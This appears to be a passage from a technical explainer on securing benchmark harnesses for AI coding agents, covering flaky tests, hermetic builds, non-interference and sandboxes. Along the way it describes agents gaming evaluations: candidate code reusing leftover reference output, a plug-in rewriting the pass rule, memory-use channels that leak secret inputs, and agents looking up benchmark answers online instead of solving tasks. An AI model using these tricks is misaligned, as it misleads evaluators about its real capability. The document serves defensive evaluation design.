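The score also measures a solution's distance from the physical limit, which speedup largely does not. Lin and colleagues found that this distance was almost unrelated to the solution's speedup over the PyTorch reference (a correlation of 0.10). A kernel can be ten times as fast as a slow reference and still take ten times as long as the hardware requires.

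Gao and colleagues use the same formula on Huawei's chips. They don't cap the score at 1, but they review any result beyond the limit, as Lin and colleagues do.

Checking against physical limits cannot catch a false time that is still slow enough to be possible. If a TF32 kernel takes 2 milliseconds on the locked H100 and the timer records only 0.5 milliseconds, the result is still above the 0.37-millisecond limit. If heat has slowed the GPU, even larger errors can pass, because the limit is calculated from the chip's stated speed.

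The check also doesn't detect a slowed reference. In the example with a speedup of 5, the candidate's time of 8 milliseconds was accurate and plausible, but the reference's time of 40 milliseconds was too high. To catch this, a harness needs an expected range for the reference's time, taken from earlier runs on the same type of GPU with the same settings and clock speed.

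## What research on test isolation found

Software engineers had trouble with shared state long before AI agents wrote code, because it made some tests pass or fail depending on which other tests ran first. Researchers have since measured how common these tests are and how much overhead isolating tests adds.

### Polluters and victims

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. An *order-dependent* test is a flaky test whose result depends only on the order in which the tests run. Here is a simple example:

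- Test A switches a program's language to French and checks that the greeting is "Bonjour".
- Test B checks that the greeting is "Hello", the program's default.
- Both pass if B runs first, but B fails if A runs first, because A never switches the language back.

Researchers call test A the *polluter*, because it leaves changed state behind, and test B the *victim*, because it reads that state. If a third test resets the language between A and B, B passes again, and the third test is a *cleaner*.

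Other tests, which researchers call *brittle*, fail alone and pass only after another test has set up something they need. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) gives an example in which one test puts text on a page and the next checks the page. A KernelBench candidate that returns the reference's leftover output is brittle in the same sense.

Programmers can overlook these problems for years because a test suite usually runs in the same order. Keeping that order is not a reliable solution, because, as *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) points out, adding or removing a test can break the others.

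### How common order dependence is

Luo, Hariri and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), searched the commit messages of Apache Software Foundation projects for "intermit" or "flak". They examined 201 likely fixes for flaky tests from 51 projects and identified the cause in 161. In 74 cases the test had not waited properly for something to finish, and in 32 there was a conflict between threads. In 19 cases, or 12%, the result depended on the order in which the tests ran.

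Nine of those 19 involved static variables, which a Java program keeps in memory until its process ends, much as Python keeps loaded modules. The other ten involved something outside the program's memory, such as a file or a network port.

Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, collected 96 dependent tests from five bug-tracking systems and traced 61% to static variables and only 15% to files or databases. The apparent conflict with Luo and colleagues' result comes largely from a single bug report about the programming tool Eclipse, which supplied 49 of the 96 tests, all with the same cause. Outside Eclipse, static variables accounted for 10 tests and files or databases for 14, with 13 unexplained. Both studies therefore suggest that resetting a program's memory would leave many dependencies in place.

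In *iDFlakies*, Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019) looked for flaky tests by running test suites many times in different orders. Their tool could handle only 945 of the 5,171 modules in 683 Java projects. It found 422 flaky tests, of which 213 (50.5%) were order-dependent. This share is much higher than Luo and colleagues' 12%, probably because reordering is especially good at exposing order-dependent tests, while Luo and colleagues counted only problems that developers had noticed and fixed.

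Order dependence usually makes a test fail when the program is correct, as it did in 94 of Zhang and colleagues' 96 cases. In the other two, it hid a bug in an Apache library for three years. Earlier tests set a variable that the library should have set itself, so the tests that could have revealed the bug passed. False passes like these are rarer but more worrying for a coding evaluation, because engineers are less likely to investigate a pass than a failure.

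### Finding dependent tests by changing the order

A suite of *n* tests has *n*! possible orders, far too many to try. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding dependent tests is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Even trying every ordered pair of the 3,875 tests in one date-and-time library would have taken about 58 days. They therefore compared some cheaper methods on four programs with 4,176 human-written tests:

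| Method | Dependent tests found | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the order once | 21 | 26 seconds |
| 10 random orders | 21 | 2.4 minutes |
| 100 random orders | 24 | 22 minutes |
| 1,000 random orders | 29 | 3.8 hours |
| Run each test alone | 23 | 26 minutes |

Running the tests in the 1,000 random orders revealed every test that the other methods found, plus four that failed only when three tests ran in a particular order.

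Lam and colleagues' results also favour random orders for a thorough search. On the 183 projects where they compared methods, running tests in random orders exposed 162 of the 184 known order-dependent tests, while reversing the order exposed 47. But a single reversed run is a good quick check, because in modules with flaky tests, half of the reversed runs had at least one failure, compared with 2.7% of runs in the original order.

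Cleaners help to explain why random orders miss some victims. Suppose a suite has one polluter, one victim and *c* cleaners. The victim fails only if the polluter runs before it with no cleaner in between, which has a probability of 1/(*c* + 2) in a random order. The chance that *r* random orders all miss the problem is:

$$P(\text{missed}) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{c+2}\right)^r$$

With no cleaners, ten random orders miss the problem about once in 1,000 times. With eight cleaners, they miss it 35% of the time.

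A test might fail in a new order for a reason unrelated to the order. Lam and colleagues' tool therefore runs the failing order again. If the test then passes, the order cannot be the only cause. One rerun is not always enough, as 29 tests looked order-dependent until a later check showed they were not.

Reading test code is a less reliable way to find flaky tests. Test B in the example above looks harmless unless the reader knows about test A. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that test code often lacks the information needed to decide whether a test is flaky. It attributes the high scores of some automatic detectors to shortcuts in the benchmarks used to evaluate them.

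### Remedies and what they cost

**Set-up and tear-down code** prepares the right conditions before each test or restores them afterwards. Developers fixed 14 of the 19 order-dependent tests in Luo and colleagues' study this way. It works only if the programmer knows everything that needs resetting, and some things cannot be reset. Bell and Kaiser, in *Unit Test Virtualization with VMVM* (2014), give an example from the web server Apache Tomcat, which reads a setting once and stores it as a constant. A later test can change the setting but not the constant, so Tomcat's code contains comments with instructions to run each of these tests in a new process.

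**A fresh process per test.** Many large projects use a new process for every test. Bell and Kaiser found this in 41% of the 591 Java projects they checked, and in 81% of those with more than 1,000 tests. They measured the cost on 20 projects:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T_{\text{separate}} - T_{\text{shared}}}{T_{\text{shared}}}$$

The average overhead of running tests in separate processes was more than 600%, so a suite that took one minute in a shared process would take more than seven minutes. The overhead ranged from 3%, in a project whose tests took about 20 seconds each, to 3,545%, in one whose tests took about 0.06 seconds each.

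Some of the extra time that isolation takes can come from the test software. *Debugging the Performance of Maven's Test Isolation* (Nie, Celik and colleagues, 2020) describes a bug in Maven, a popular Java build tool, that added about 350 milliseconds to each test process. Across 29 projects, the tests took 588 seconds in shared processes and 4,485 seconds in separate ones. Fixing the bug reduced the time in separate processes to 2,781 seconds, which removed about 44% of the extra time.

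Running each test in its own process is usually practical for a coding-agent benchmark. The repaired version of Maven takes about a quarter of a second to start and stop each process, which would add about 30 seconds to a task with 120 tests, the SWE-bench average. An agent may work on a task for hours. The estimate is rough because Maven is a Java tool and SWE-bench uses Python.

**Resetting only what changed.** Bell and Kaiser's tool, VMVM, keeps all the tests in one process but gives each a clean start:

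1. Before the tests run, VMVM analyses the program to find the classes (units of Java code) whose static variables cannot carry anything from one test to the next. It leaves these alone.
2. It adds checks to the program wherever the code uses any other class, and records which of these classes each test uses.
3. After each test, it marks those classes as needing a reset.
4. When a later test uses a marked class, VMVM first runs the class's start-up code again, which restores its original values.

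On the same 20 projects, VMVM took 62% less time on average than separate processes. Without isolation, 68 tests in two of the projects wrongly failed, but none did with VMVM. Nie and colleagues note that developers would have to update such a complicated tool for each new version of Java.

VMVM does not reset files or databases, and separate processes don't either. In *Vroom*, Bell, Melski and colleagues (2015) ran up to eight tests at once, each in its own process, and in 5 of the 20 projects some tests failed when they should have passed. Some shared a temporary folder, and the first to finish deleted it while another still needed it. Others tried to use the same network port. They solved this by dividing the tests among virtual machines, each with its own file system and network connection. The conflicts did not occur when the tests ran one at a time, so a harness that runs several candidates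 at once needs stronger isolation than one that runs them in turn.

### Flaky results in coding-agent benchmarks

Agents add another source of variation because they write different code each time. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes running three models twice on SWE-bench Pro. Each model got the same result both times on 80% to 88% of the tasks. The tests for the remaining tasks are not necessarily flaky, since a model may have written a working patch in one run and a faulty one in the other. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) likewise distinguishes an agent whose behaviour varies from a test that gives different results on the same code.

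An evaluator can separate the two by saving a patch and running the verifier on it several times. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) similarly replays patches that had already passed while changing which software libraries are available.

Agents may also write flaky tests. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic scan flagged tests written by agents as possibly flaky more often than tests written by people, at average rates of 0.435 and 0.301. Random values and file access were the main reasons for the difference. But the scan read the code without running it, so this is weak evidence of how the tests behave.

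A common response to flaky tests can make a benchmark less accurate. Luo and colleagues report that developers usually rerun a failed test and accept it if any run passes. At Google, the limit was ten reruns. This saves developers from investigating false alarms, but it also gives a wrong patch more chances. If a wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in ten runs is:

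$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

### Applying these methods to a harness

Changing the run order can also reveal accidental pollution in a harness. An engineer could time the reference before loading the candidate and again after running it. If the reference is consistently slower the second time, the candidate may be a polluter and the reference its victim. Running the candidate without the reference would show whether it depends on a leftover answer, and scoring submissions in a different order could reveal files left by earlier trials. These checks take little effort and would also catch some crude cheating.

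Methods that find dependent tests by reordering them are much weaker against candidate code written to avoid detection. Reordering works on ordinary test suites because nobody designed the tests that alter shared state to hide what they do. Hostile code might behave properly when it runs alone, or undo its changes before anyone checks. A score that changes with the order shows that something is wrong, but a steady score is not good evidence of isolation. Zhang and colleagues' methods cannot guarantee finding every dependent test even in an ordinary suite.

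Their definition of a test also assumes that the rule for passing stays fixed. They write the result of test *t* in environment *E* as *R*(*t*|*E*), where *E* includes variables, files and operating-system services. Under this definition, one test can affect another's result only by changing *E*. In a shared process, candidate code can also change the rule, as the plug-in did on SWE-bench. A harness could then run the tests in every possible order and get the same false result each time.

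Candidate code can also interfere with tear-down code that runs in its process, so a report that the clean-up succeeded is weak evidence that it did. VMVM was not built for hostile code either. Bell and Kaiser contrast it with sandboxes, which restrict what a program can access. VMVM allows normal access and reverses the effects later.

A fresh process is a better defence because the operating system discards the old process's memory, whatever the candidate's code did to it. But the new process stays clean only until it loads that code.

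## What hermetic builds guarantee

A fresh process starts with clean memory, but it still depends on the files, programs and settings of the machine it runs on. Software engineers have long had this problem with builds, which turn source code into executable programs. A build may work on one laptop and fail on another because only the first has a library that nobody listed as a requirement.

A hermetic build uses only declared inputs, so software that happens to be on the machine has no effect on the result:

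$$\text{output} = f(\text{declared inputs})$$

*Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2018) defines a build as correct if it leaves its inputs unchanged and if recomputing any output from the finished files gives the value already stored there. Similarly, in an evaluation, the candidate should not change the test files, and anyone who reruns the reference should get the same expected answer.

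### How Nix and Bazel control the inputs

Nix, a tool for building and installing software, identifies inputs with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

As Dolstra (2006) explains in *The Purely Functional Software Deployment Model*, Nix hashes everything that goes into a build: the source code, the build script, its settings, and every tool and library it uses. Those tools and libraries have hashes of their own, so the calculation is recursive:

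$$h(\text{program}) = H\big(\text{source},\ \text{script},\ \text{settings},\ h(\text{tool}_1),\ \dots,\ h(\text{tool}_n)\big)$$

Nix puts this hash in the name of the folder where it stores the result. In Dolstra's example, the Firefox browser uses GTK, a library for drawing windows, so a new version of GTK changes Firefox's hash. The old Firefox stays in its own folder and keeps using the old GTK.

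Hashing the declared inputs does not stop a build from using others, so Nix also controls the conditions in which the build runs:

1. It creates an empty temporary folder for the build to work in.
2. It clears the environment variables and sets the home folder to one that does not exist, so programs cannot pick up a user's personal settings.
3. It runs the build script.
4. It sets the date on every output file to 1 January 1970 and makes the files read-only.

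In 2006 a Nix build script could still call a compiler elsewhere on the machine. Dolstra reduced this risk by modifying Nix's own compiler and linker so they didn't search the usual system folders. Nix has since gained a sandbox that hides most of the machine's other files.

According to the documentation for Bazel, Google's build tool, hermetic build systems treat tools as source code by downloading specific versions of compilers and managing them along with the project. Bazel divides a build into small steps called actions, and it can run each action in a sandbox whose only files are the action's declared inputs. If a programmer forgets to declare a file, the action fails instead of silently using whatever version the machine has. On Linux, the sandbox can also separate the action's processes and network access from the rest of the machine, according to Bazel for Humans, an unofficial guide.

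Some builds need files from the internet. Nix allows this if the programmer declares the hash of the expected file in advance, and it rejects a download that doesn't match.

Hermetic builds also save time. If the inputs have the same hashes as in an earlier build, the tool can fetch the stored result instead of rebuilding it. Bazel can share these results across a team, so an engineer may never have to compile a file that a colleague has already compiled.

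In practice, undeclared inputs still reach Bazel builds. Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022) describes Bazel as less strict than Nix and lists ways a project can lose its hermeticity. In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan recorded 150 million file operations during builds of 70 open-source Bazel projects and identified 2,439 non-hermetic dependency packages, about 35 per project. A harness designer who adopts Bazel therefore still has to check what each run reads.

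### Why a hermetic build may not be reproducible

A build is reproducible if repeating it gives the same bytes. Bazel's documentation includes this in its definition of hermetic, but VirtusLab's *2.3 Hermeticity & Sandboxing* treats declared inputs and stable outputs as separate requirements. Separating them is more useful for an evaluation because they fail for different reasons.

A build that declares all its files can still give different results from one run to the next. It may write the current time into its output or choose a random name for a temporary file. The clock and the source of randomness are technically undeclared inputs, but an ordinary build sandbox does not hide them. If several threads add to one total, the answer can also depend on which finishes first, because computers round decimal numbers after every addition. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001,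 while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

A build can also be reproducible without being hermetic. A build that uses the machine's own compiler may give identical results all year, then different ones after someone updates the compiler. Running a build twice on the same machine is therefore a poor test of whether it declares all its inputs.

### DetTrace and the cost of full control

*Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski et al., 2020) presents DetTrace, a tool meant to remove the remaining variation. DetTrace runs unmodified Linux programs in a container and intercepts their requests to the operating system, so that everything inside should depend only on the container's settings and initial files.

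| Source of variation | What DetTrace does |
| --- | --- |
| Clock | Returns a count of how many times the program has asked for the time |
| Random numbers | Generates them from a fixed seed |
| Threads | Runs the threads of each process one at a time |
| Order of files in a folder | Sorts them by name |
| Processor details | Reports the same simple processor on every machine |

DetTrace was tested on 15,761 packages from an old version of Debian, a Linux distribution. Without DetTrace, none of the packages came out identical when built twice, because the packaging tool recorded the time. Even with those timestamps removed, only 24% matched. With DetTrace, all 12,130 packages that finished building were identical both times. The other 3,631, or 23%, took too long or needed something that DetTrace did not support, such as network connections.

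They also built 1,000 of the packages on two machines with different processors and Linux versions. All 1,000 matched, but only after they fixed a source of variation they had not seen on a single type of machine: the two systems reported different sizes for identical folders.

Package builds took 3.49 times as long on average with DetTrace. The slowdown depends mainly on how often a program makes system calls. A biology program that spent nearly all its time calculating slowed by less than 2%. Training a small image-recognition model took about 17 times as long as it did without DetTrace on 16 processor cores, mostly because DetTrace ran the program's threads one at a time. That test used only the CPU, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for GPU kernels.

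A 3.49-times slowdown might be acceptable for benchmarks like SWE-bench if it removed flaky results. But DetTrace is unsuitable for speed benchmarks. If the toy harness ran inside it, the clock would advance by one unit between the start and end of each sort, however long the sort took. Every candidate would get a speedup of exactly 1, unless one of the sorting functions read the clock itself.

### Mistakes and hostile code

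A build can be hermetic or reproducible without being secure. Dolstra says it would be easy to write a contrived build script that reads undeclared files from Nix's store. He left this possible because real build scripts do not do it. DetTrace also depends on programs cooperating. It reports that the processor lacks certain instructions whose results vary, but a program can ignore this and use them anyway. Navarro Leija and colleagues state that DetTrace is not meant to handle hostile programs.

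These are reasonable choices for build tools, whose users want their own builds to work. An AI agent under evaluation may benefit from breaking the rules, so a harness needs barriers that withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

Even perfectly enforced hermeticity does not ensure that the declared inputs are suitable. A container image with a fixed hash gives every agent the same files, including the human fix if the project's history still contains it. A hermetic harness also would not block the SWE-bench plug-in, because the plug-in is part of the patch, which is a declared input.

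### Non-interference

Non-interference, a concept from computer security, fits an evaluation more closely. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it to define what a secure system should prevent. SRI, where the theory originated, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what is later visible to the other part. On a military computer, for example, an ordinary user's screen should look the same whether or not someone with a higher clearance has been working on secret files.

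In a coding evaluation, the candidate should not interfere with the reference. For any two candidates *a* and *b*, the reference should give the same output and have the same distribution of running times:

$$\text{output}_{\text{ref}}(a) = \text{output}_{\text{ref}}(b), \qquad P(T_{\text{ref}} \mid a) = P(T_{\text{ref}} \mid b)$$

The condition for time uses a distribution because running times vary even when nothing interferes.

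This definition covers every kind of shared state, including kinds the designer has not thought of. A replaced clock, an altered library and a changed GPU setting all violate it if they affect the reference. But because the definition applies to every possible candidate, no number of successful trials can prove non-interference, although one candidate that changes the reference's results is enough to disprove it.

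A hermetic reference run would satisfy the condition for output if the reference is deterministic and the candidate cannot change the reference's declared inputs. It would not satisfy the condition for running time, because a candidate can affect that time by heating the GPU, without touching any file.

The reference should not interfere with the candidate either, as it does when it leaves the answer in GPU memory. The score has to depend on the candidate, but only through the candidate's answer and running time.

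### Declared inputs for the toy harness

The toy harness does three jobs that affect correctness. If each were a separate hermetic run, the inputs would be:

| Run | Declared inputs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | Reference code, list to sort, Python installation, settings | Expected answer |
| Candidate | Candidate code, the same list, Python installation, settings | Candidate's answer |
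| Comparison | Both answers, comparison code, Python installation, settings | Pass or fail |

The original script violates the requirements in all three rows. The candidate's code is an undeclared input to both the reference run and the comparison, and the expected answer is an undeclared input to the candidate run.

The script also generates the list without a fixed seed and never saves it, so nobody could repeat the run with the same inputs. The harness could instead choose a new list for each evaluation and save it to a file.

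Each job would then run in its own process with a private folder containing only the inputs in its row. The candidate would write its answer as plain numbers. The comparison program would read these as data, so the candidate could no longer supply the rule for judging its answer, though the answer could still be wrong.

### Images, test files and downloads

One habit from build engineering that transfers well to a harness is storing the finished container image and referring to it by its hash. Keeping only the recipe for the image is less reliable, because the recipe may produce something different next time. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) tests for this by building each image twice and comparing the hashes. If they differ, it fixes the timestamps and tries again, then looks for differences in the files.

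A harness can also record the hashes of its test files and check them before scoring. This check has to run somewhere the candidate code cannot access. A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed, so the test itself may still be poor.

Most runs need no network access. If a task requires a library, the harness can download it before the run and check its hash, as Nix does.

Dolstra describes another precaution that Nix takes on shared computers. It runs each build under its own user account and stops every process belonging to that account before accepting the output. Removing write permission alone would not be enough, because a background process that already had the file open could still change it. A harness should likewise stop every process the candidate started before reading the candidate's answer.

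### Caches as shared state

A build cache that several runs use is shared state. In Dolstra's example, Alice and Bob use the same Nix store. Alice downloads a prebuilt program from a malicious server, and Nix stores it under a name calculated from the program's declared inputs. Bob later requests the same program from a server he trusts. Because the name already exists in the store, Nix gives him Alice's copy.

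Dolstra solves this by naming each result by the hash of its own contents. The malicious and genuine copies then have different names, and each user can keep a separate record of which result to trust for which inputs. The content hash shows that a file matches the record, but someone still has to make sure the record is right.

In an evaluation, the simplest protection is to let only the harness write to the cache, and only with results from runs without candidate code. Candidates may read the cached compiled libraries, but not the expected answers.

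Caches can go wrong without any hostile code. Mokhov and colleagues describe a "Frankenbuild", in which a build tool combines results from different runs. In their example, one step measures a program's performance and a second turns the measurements into a report. The cache later loses the measurements but keeps the report. The build tool then measures again, gets slightly different results, and pairs them with the old report because the source code has not changed.

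The toy harness could have the same problem if it cached the expected answer under the hash of the program that generates random lists. That program might produce a new list while the cache returned the answer for an old one, and a correct candidate would fail. Using the hash of the list itself would avoid this.

### Why running time is different

Mokhov and colleagues call a task volatile if its result can change on every run. They suggest giving such a task an extra input, "RealWorld", that is always different, so the build tool never reuses an old result. Running time is volatile in this sense because it depends on the state of the machine as well as on the code and the data. Mokhov and colleagues doubt that any sandbox captures every dependency down to the processor model and its microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip.

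A harness can still store the reference's time, as SOL-ExecBench does with its baselines. This keeps the candidate from slowing the reference, but the comparison is fair only if the machine is in a similar state when the candidate runs. Timing the reference again handles changes in the machine better, but exposes the reference to any interference from the candidate.

Evaluators who measure it again can at least test for interference, by timing the reference after a candidate that does nothing and again after the real one. If the two sets of timings are independent and each mean has an uncertainty of 0.3%, as in the KernelBench example, the difference between the means has an uncertainty of:

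$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.4\%$$

A 1% gap would then be unlikely to come from random noise. It might still come from a gradual change in temperature, so the evaluators would need to vary the order of the two candidates. A smaller gap would not prove that the candidate had no effect, but it would limit how much the candidate could have changed the speedup in those runs.

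## Sandboxes for untrusted code

The sandboxes in Nix and Bazel mainly catch honest mistakes. Organisers of programming contests need stronger ones because they run code from strangers who have a reason to cheat. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, an automatic judge compiles each submission, runs it on secret inputs within time and memory limits, and checks the output. Coding benchmarks work in much the same way, and contest organisers faced many of the same problems first.

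### Attacks on contest judges

Forišek, in *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006), collected the known attacks on contest judges and tried almost all of them on test installations. Several resemble the benchmark flaws of the last few years:

| What the submission could reach | Effect on the result | What closes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's program for comparing outputs | A replacement reported a match although the submission had answered nothing | No write access to the judge's tools |
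| A temporary folder that lasted from one test to the next | Later tests reused earlier work and finished sooner | An empty folder for every test |
| A timer that covered only the first process | Work in a second process cost no time | One total for all processes |
| Files that the compiler could read | The submission could include the official solution | Compiling inside the sandbox, with the solution stored elsewhere |

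The build is easy to overlook because engineers tend to concentrate on what happens when the program runs. Mareš (2021) explains in *Security of Grading Systems* that compilers need many unexpected files, which tempts organisers to let them read large parts of the disk. The submission can then read anything the compiler can. A benchmark that builds the candidate's code therefore needs to isolate the build as carefully as the test run. Builds also need a time limit to guard against slow honest submissions as well as cheats. The IOI introduced one after an honest submission took about 90 seconds to compile.

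Many of the judges Forišek examined searched the source code for the names of forbidden operations. He got past several of these searches and recommended checking what a program does when it runs.

Secret test inputs can leak through reported results, however well the sandbox works. Many contests tell contestants how each test ended and how much time and memory the program used. A program can therefore signal part of a secret input by using a chosen amount of memory. Mareš estimates that memory use, reported in whole megabytes up to 256, can carry 8 bits of information per test, so ten tests could carry 80. An agent that can submit repeatedly and see detailed results can extract inputs the same way. The harness can reduce this leak by reporting less between attempts.

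### How Isolate limits a program

A program opens files and starts processes by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Older judging systems for programming contests paused the program at every system call while a monitor checked whether to allow it. In *A New Contest Sandbox*, Mareš and Blackham (2012) measured the slowdown with a program that made a million system calls. The program took 3.56 seconds on its own and 9.26 seconds with the monitor. Few contest tasks make more than 10,000 calls, but a task in which two programs exchange messages can easily exceed a million.

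Monitoring also had a security flaw. In a program with several threads, one could change a file name after the monitor approved it but before the kernel used it. Organisers couldn't ban threads, because languages such as Java start several automatically.

Isolate, the sandbox that Mareš and Blackham built, lets the program make system calls but restricts what those calls can reach. It relies on two Linux features that Docker containers also use. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other running processes. Control groups measure and limit the resources that the whole group uses.

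| Resource | Limit in Isolate |
| --- | --- |
| Files | Standard libraries are read-only; the program can write to one working folder, up to a quota |
| Other processes | The program can see and stop only processes in its own sandbox |
| Network | No network devices, so connections have nowhere to go |
| Memory | One limit for all the program's processes together |
| Processor time | One limit for all the processes together |
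| Elapsed time | A longer limit, to stop programs that wait forever |

The million-call program took 3.56 seconds with Isolate, the same as without a sandbox. According to the IOI's *isolate* page, Mareš still maintains it, and its best-known use is in CMS, the contest system that the IOI runs.

Accurate timing proved harder than restricting access. Until 2007, Linux estimated a program's processor time by checking which program was running at each clock tick. A program that slept at the right moments could run most of the time and have almost none of it counted. Linux now records when each program starts and stops running, which prevents this. Programs on different processor cores still compete for memory bandwidth and cache, so Mareš and Blackham recommend reserving some cores for the sandbox and fixing the processor's speed. The IOI still takes such precautions. According to IOI 2025's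 *Grading Environment* (2025), the grading computers were identical to the contestants' machines, except that the organisers had turned off automatic speed changes and the feature that lets two threads share a core.

Repeatability can conflict with security. Linux normally places a program's memory at different addresses on each run, which makes some attacks harder. Mareš and Blackham turn this off, because a program with a memory bug might otherwise pass on one run and crash on the next. This seems a reasonable trade for a contest, where scores shouldn't depend on luck.

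Mareš and Blackham don't claim to have covered every risk. To prove that they had, they would have to prove the whole Linux kernel correct, and a later kernel might add a kind of object that no existing namespace covers.

### From user accounts to virtual machines

The kernel is the main thing that a sandbox like Isolate still shares with the host. Stronger barriers reduce the candidate's contact with it.

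The simplest barrier is a separate user account, like the ones Nix uses on shared computers. With the right file permissions, it stops the candidate from changing the harness's files or ending its processes. But an account alone doesn't limit network access or the total memory the candidate's processes use, and processes under different accounts can still exchange data through shared memory.

A container adds namespaces and control groups, but the candidate code's system calls still go directly to the host's kernel. A flaw in how the kernel handles any of these calls could let the code escape the container.

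gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel in between. This program, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process and handles most of the candidate's system calls itself. A candidate that takes control of the Sentry has reached only a process with few permissions.

Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation hardware prevents this guest kernel from accessing the host's memory. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) say in *Firecracker* that Amazon built it because cloud companies run many customers' code on the same hardware and couldn't accept either the weaker security of containers or the overhead of traditional virtual machines.

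Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, compared these designs on a kernel with about 350 system calls. They also counted the lines of kernel code that ran during tests of the processor, network, memory and files:

| Barrier | Host system calls allowed | Lines of host kernel code that ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All | 63,163 |
| Container | All except 44 | 90,595 |
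| gVisor | 53, made by the Sentry | 91,161 |
| Firecracker | 36, made by the Firecracker process | 77,392 |

Every barrier increased the amount of host kernel code in use, and gVisor used slightly more than a container. More code means more places for a flaw, so it is unsafe to assume that a sandbox's own kernel replaces the host's. But line counts are a poor way to rank security. Candidate code in a container makes calls to the host kernel itself and chooses their contents, whereas in gVisor it must first take control of the Sentry, and even then it can make only a few dozen kinds of call.

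Programs on the same machine can slow one another down whichever of these barriers separates them. When Anjali and colleagues ran ten copies of a calculation at once on a ten-core machine, each copy ran 23% slower than a single copy running alone, and the choice of barrier made little difference. A speed benchmark therefore needs a physical machine to itself, even if it runs inside a virtual machine.

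### What the stronger barriers cost

Sandbox start-up adds little time to most coding benchmarks. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured the time to create and remove a container through Docker. An ordinary container took 1.01 seconds and gVisor took 1.12 to 1.18, depending on how it intercepted system calls. Firecracker boots in about 100 to 150 milliseconds, according to Colyer's summary of the Firecracker paper (2020). That figure excludes the Docker steps included in the container and gVisor times, so it does not show that Firecracker is faster than a container. Each Firecracker machine adds about 3 MB of memory, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, a traditional virtual machine program.

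Once the program is running, how much a sandbox slows it depends on what the program does. Pure calculation ran at about the same speed in every sandbox Anjali and colleagues tested. A network round trip took 149 microseconds from a container, 319 from gVisor and 371 from Firecracker.

gVisor performed worst on file access. Opening and closing a file on the host took 518 microseconds in gVisor, because a separate helper process has to open it, compared with 2.4 microseconds in an ordinary container. Importing Python libraries usually took two to four times as long as in an ordinary container, which matters for benchmarks such as SWE-bench, whose tests import whole projects. Keeping the libraries in gVisor's own in-memory file system cut import times by 40% to 70%.

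These costs can distort a speed benchmark even if the reference and the candidate run in identical sandboxes. Suppose the reference calculates for 10 milliseconds and opens no files, while the candidate calculates for 4 milliseconds and opens ten. With Young and colleagues' figures, the speedups would be:

$$\text{container: } \frac{10}{4 + 0.024} \approx 2.5 \qquad \text{gVisor: } \frac{10}{4 + 5.18} \approx 1.1$$

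A benchmark designer can avoid most of this by loading files before the timer starts.

Current versions of gVisor may be faster. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a new way to intercept system calls and recommended it to anyone using the older debugger-based method or running gVisor inside a virtual machine. Running it inside a virtual machine is common, since many evaluators rent virtual machines from cloud companies.

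### Sharing a GPU

A GPU complicates all of these designs because it needs a driver, a large piece of software that runs partly inside the kernel. Containers on one machine share the host's driver, and a flaw in it could let code in one container affect the others. gVisor also relies on the host's driver and passes permitted requests on to it.

A full virtual machine can control a whole GPU and run its own copy of the driver, so the candidate no longer needs the host's driver. Firecracker provides few virtual devices, to limit what an attacker can reach. Anjali and colleagues describe its virtual disk and network card but no GPU, so isolating a GPU benchmark this way generally requires a heavier virtual machine.

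NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can also divide a data-centre GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own compute units, memory and share of the L2 cache. A program in one partition can't read another's memory or fill its cache. The partitions still share a power budget and heat the same chip, so a demanding job in one may lower the clock speed of the rest.

MIG works well for running several correctness checks at once. It is less suitable for timing, because a kernel tuned for one seventh of a GPU may not be the fastest on a whole one. It also doesn't protect the reference's output when the harness runs the reference and then the candidate on the same partition, because that output may still be in memory.

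### Sandboxes for agent evaluations

An agent needs more freedom than a contest submission because it may have to install software, start servers or use the web. Isolate's rules would prevent much of that.

For large evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues' harness for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard creates, configures and removes hundreds of virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. They ran 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt, so the isolation must have cost less than that.

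The harness also keeps the software that sets up a benchmark separate from the agent's environment. Kapoor and colleagues did this to prevent conflicts between library versions, but it also makes the benchmark harder for an agent to alter. The separation did not stop agents from finding answers elsewhere. In the records, some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, instead of solving the task.

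The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. In August 2025, it released a set of sandboxing plug-ins for Inspect. AISI explains that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need, and that existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some, for example, could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. Inspect's extensions include one that runs each sandbox as a virtual machine and another that controls individual commands and file operations. Evaluators can therefore choose a level of isolation that suits the risk of each task.

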